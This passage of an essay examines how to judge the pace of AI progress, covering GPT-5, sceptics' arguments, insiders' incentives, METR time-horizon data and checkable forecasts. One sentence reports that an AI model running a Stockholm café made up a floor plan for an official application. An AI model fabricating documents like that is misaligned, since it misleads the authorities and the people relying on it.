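GPT-5 stayed on trend. It scored 13.4 points higher than o1-mini, which was released eleven months earlier. At the trend's pace of 14 points a year, the expected gain was 12.6 points. Much of the public was disappointed because OpenAI's product names and demonstrations had led it to expect more.

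The name GPT-5 suggested another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the ECI, GPT-5 was a huge improvement on GPT-4, but users had already received most of that improvement through models with other names, such as o1 and o3. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the new model a small step for intelligence and counted o1 and o3 among the earlier shocks. OpenAI had demonstrated o3 in December 2024, with benchmark results far beyond what people anticipated. Wildeford recalls that its eventual release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. Anyone who had taken the December demonstration into account saw little new in GPT-5 the following August.

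The best sceptical argument of that summer did not depend on GPT-5. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) rejected the common explanation that large companies were failing to use AI because their managers resisted change. He thought it was hard to get humanlike work out of language models at all. A central problem was their lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job as a human employee does.

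This argument has held up fairly well. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning by July 2026, and METR's trial in early 2025 also found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. But many people also concluded that agents would remain of little use until someone solved such problems. Karpathy, for example, said in October 2025 that making agents work would take another decade. He changed his mind two months later.

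Dwarkesh was right that models' inability to learn on the job was a real weakness, but programmers turned out not to need that ability. Ordinary refinement gave many of them what they did need, a model that made fewer mistakes at each step.

### The acceleration stories of 2026

Wiblin recorded a video explaining why experts expected artificial general intelligence later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, the mood had reversed again, and he called the video possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever released.

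As an example of naive extrapolation, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400% and at that rate would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028. The growth rate covered less than six months, during which programmers had suddenly begun to trust agents with whole jobs.

Public test scores gave much less reason for excitement. The top score rose 7.4 points in the six months between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is a rate of about 15 points a year, about the same as in the year before.

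The claim of acceleration was better supported for Anthropic alone. After the Mythos jump in April, METR's November assessment found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the change was less sudden than the headlines suggested. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, so readers who had followed the company's figures had little reason to change their minds abruptly in November.

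Repeated coverage was a problem here too. News outlets in India, the United States and Argentina reported METR's finding, but all their stories were based on one investigation of one company.

By 2026, the sceptics' strongest evidence came from tests that resemble running a business. Wiblin describes several, including two by Andon Labs, which put AI models in charge of real shops. The model running a café in Stockholm arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and managed them through Slack. It also made up a floor plan for an official application and sometimes failed to order food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A shop in San Francisco run by another model went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent.

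Artificial tests show a similar gap between short, clear tasks and longer, messier ones.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine business | About $10,000, compared with an estimated $60,000 or more for a good human player |
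| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | Fable 5 met every requirement in about 3% of tasks |

The first result probably overstates the AI's ability, because other AI models graded it. The shops are also a hard test, since many new cafés run by people fail too. Still, the sceptics were right that high scores on well-specified tasks did not mean AI could run a business.

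These results are weaker evidence about pace. A year earlier, models had made only about $1,000 on Vending-Bench, so they were improving on messy work as well. Wiblin regrets that no test can show whether they are improving faster or slower on messy work than on clean tasks. A café that loses money shows how far AI still has to go, but measuring its rate of progress would take several such experiments over the years.

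### What are company leaders' statements worth?

In October 2024, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told a conference there was a lot of "low-hanging fruit" for improving reasoning models. In early December, according to The Listener, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the low-hanging fruit is gone". Weeks earlier, he had promised "more to come" after an experimental Gemini model topped a popular leaderboard. By the end of March 2025, Google held the ECI record with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

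All of these people had something to gain from what they said. Sutskever had promoted scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money for it. By November 2024 he was running Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with much less computing power than its rivals, so he would have benefited if scaling had stopped working. Sam Altman answered the sceptics with "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no deviations from scaling laws. A slowdown could have frightened both companies' investors.

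A speaker's interests can make a statement uninformative even if it is true. If a chief executive would promise rapid progress whether or not the next model was good, the promise should not change anyone's belief about the model. An admission that a model has disappointed is more informative because it goes against the company's interests, though it is less so if the company is about to sell an alternative.

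Narayanan and colleagues go further, advising people to stop deferring to insiders' predictions about technology. They argue that companies are at most a few months ahead of outsiders in what they know, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models and methods. They add that technical expertise is also common in universities, and that long-range forecasts depend at least as much on business and society as on technology. They cite the industry's overconfidence about self-driving cars as an example of its poor forecasting record.

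Their own essay shows that outsiders can work out a lot from public evidence. On their CORE-Bench test, where agents try to reproduce published research, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 24% with the reasoning model o1-mini. They suspected unsuitable prompting and a lack of training with tools, which they considered fairly easy to fix. They thought that fixing these problems might let agents build complete apps from a single prompt. A year later, programmers were reporting that Claude could do this.

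But a few months of extra knowledge matters a great deal when judging the current pace. Altman dismissed talk of a wall about a month before OpenAI demonstrated o3, so he may already have known some of the results that surprised outsiders. METR's finding about Anthropic also depended partly on unreleased models. So insiders can be useful sources on what their laboratories have just achieved, even if their forecasts for the next several years deserve no special trust.

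Words such as "slow" are hard to interpret without knowing what the speaker expected. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said recent progress had been "surprisingly slow". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that he also promised significant improvements in the short term and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term.

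Growth in the ECI had not slowed. GPT-5.5 Pro beat the record from seven weeks earlier by 3.2 points, compared with the 1.9 expected from the trend. Pachocki may sincerely have hoped for more, but calling past progress slow also makes the next product sound more impressive. By September, GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to about the level expected from the old trend. That doesn't refute his forecast, because he gave no date and no measure for "extremely significant".

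Marketing language has the same defect. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence". Less than five months later, the company introduced Astra as "a new generation of intelligence". These phrases don't help readers compare the two advances.

Anthropic's forecast is easier to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The deadline has not passed, but the forecast looks doubtful. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November 2026, its staff found none of the results useful.

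### Forecasts that can be wrong

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged GPT-5 more carefully than most commentators. He compared it with an expectation he had stated earlier and published how far he had changed his mind. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. With progress that fast, the best models might by then have reached a time horizon of eight hours, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

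Greenblatt did not conclude that progress had stalled. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than its historical average of 210 days. He added that o3 might have caused a one-time bump and that progress since then might have been closer to the old rate.

He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change means he considered the evidence about 1.9 times as likely if full automation was not coming by 2029 as if it was. In the invented example, one "wall" story moves the reader by a factor of 1.5, so more than seven months of measurements moved him only slightly more than one story moves that reader.

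A reader of a Redwood Research post (2025) asked whether it made too much of a single release. According to a reply under the post, most of the update came from the year's progress up to then, and GPT-5 was just the occasion for writing it down. Basing an update on a year of progress is a good way to avoid overreacting to a launch.

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Greenblatt's change from 25% to 15% will improve his score from 0.0625 to 0.0225 if AI research is not fully automated by 2029, and worsen it from 0.5625 to 0.7225 if it is. Nobody can settle this before 2029, but he also made a forecast that can already be tested.

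He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. The table projects that forecast from GPT-5's horizon and compares it with METR's later results.

| Model | Date | Forecast | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 6.1 hours | At least 16 hours |

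So far the forecast has been too low. The comparison is rough because METR's intervals are wide and it measured the last two models on a newer set of tasks. But even if GPT-5's horizon would have been 50% longer on the newer tasks, the forecast for April would be only about 9 hours. By METR's central estimates, no model had reached an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but Opus 4.6 did six months later.

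Greenblatt did better with his broader prediction that progress would feel relatively steady for a year or two, at least as measured by the ECI. But he was probably too cautious about 2026. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below what METR later estimated for Anthropic. METR's estimate surprised its own team too. Careful forecasters had allowed for faster progress than occurred in 2025, and then underestimated progress in 2026.

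*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gives dates for the steps by which AI might take over AI research. In November 2026, thezvi judged that METR's estimate of a doubled pace put reality several months ahead of the scenario, which many people had considered extreme. But this comparison covers only one step, and it would favour the scenario less if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3, the low end of METR's range.

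The scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagreed about how fast progress would be before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that time horizons would double at least twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend during that period, or about every 85 days on average. Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. METR's later fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, and the third-hand figure from November 2026 is about 110 days. Progress has therefore been faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the 85-day pace.

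A forecaster can also say in advance which result would change their mind. In July 2026, Wiblin attributed the Mythos jump to the model's size. He expected a similar jump every year or two, whenever a company trained a new largest model, with progress at the old pace in between. But he stressed that he had little data and said nobody should be shocked if Anthropic's next release showed progress speeding up again. When the later scores came in, his readers knew which part of his view to revise.
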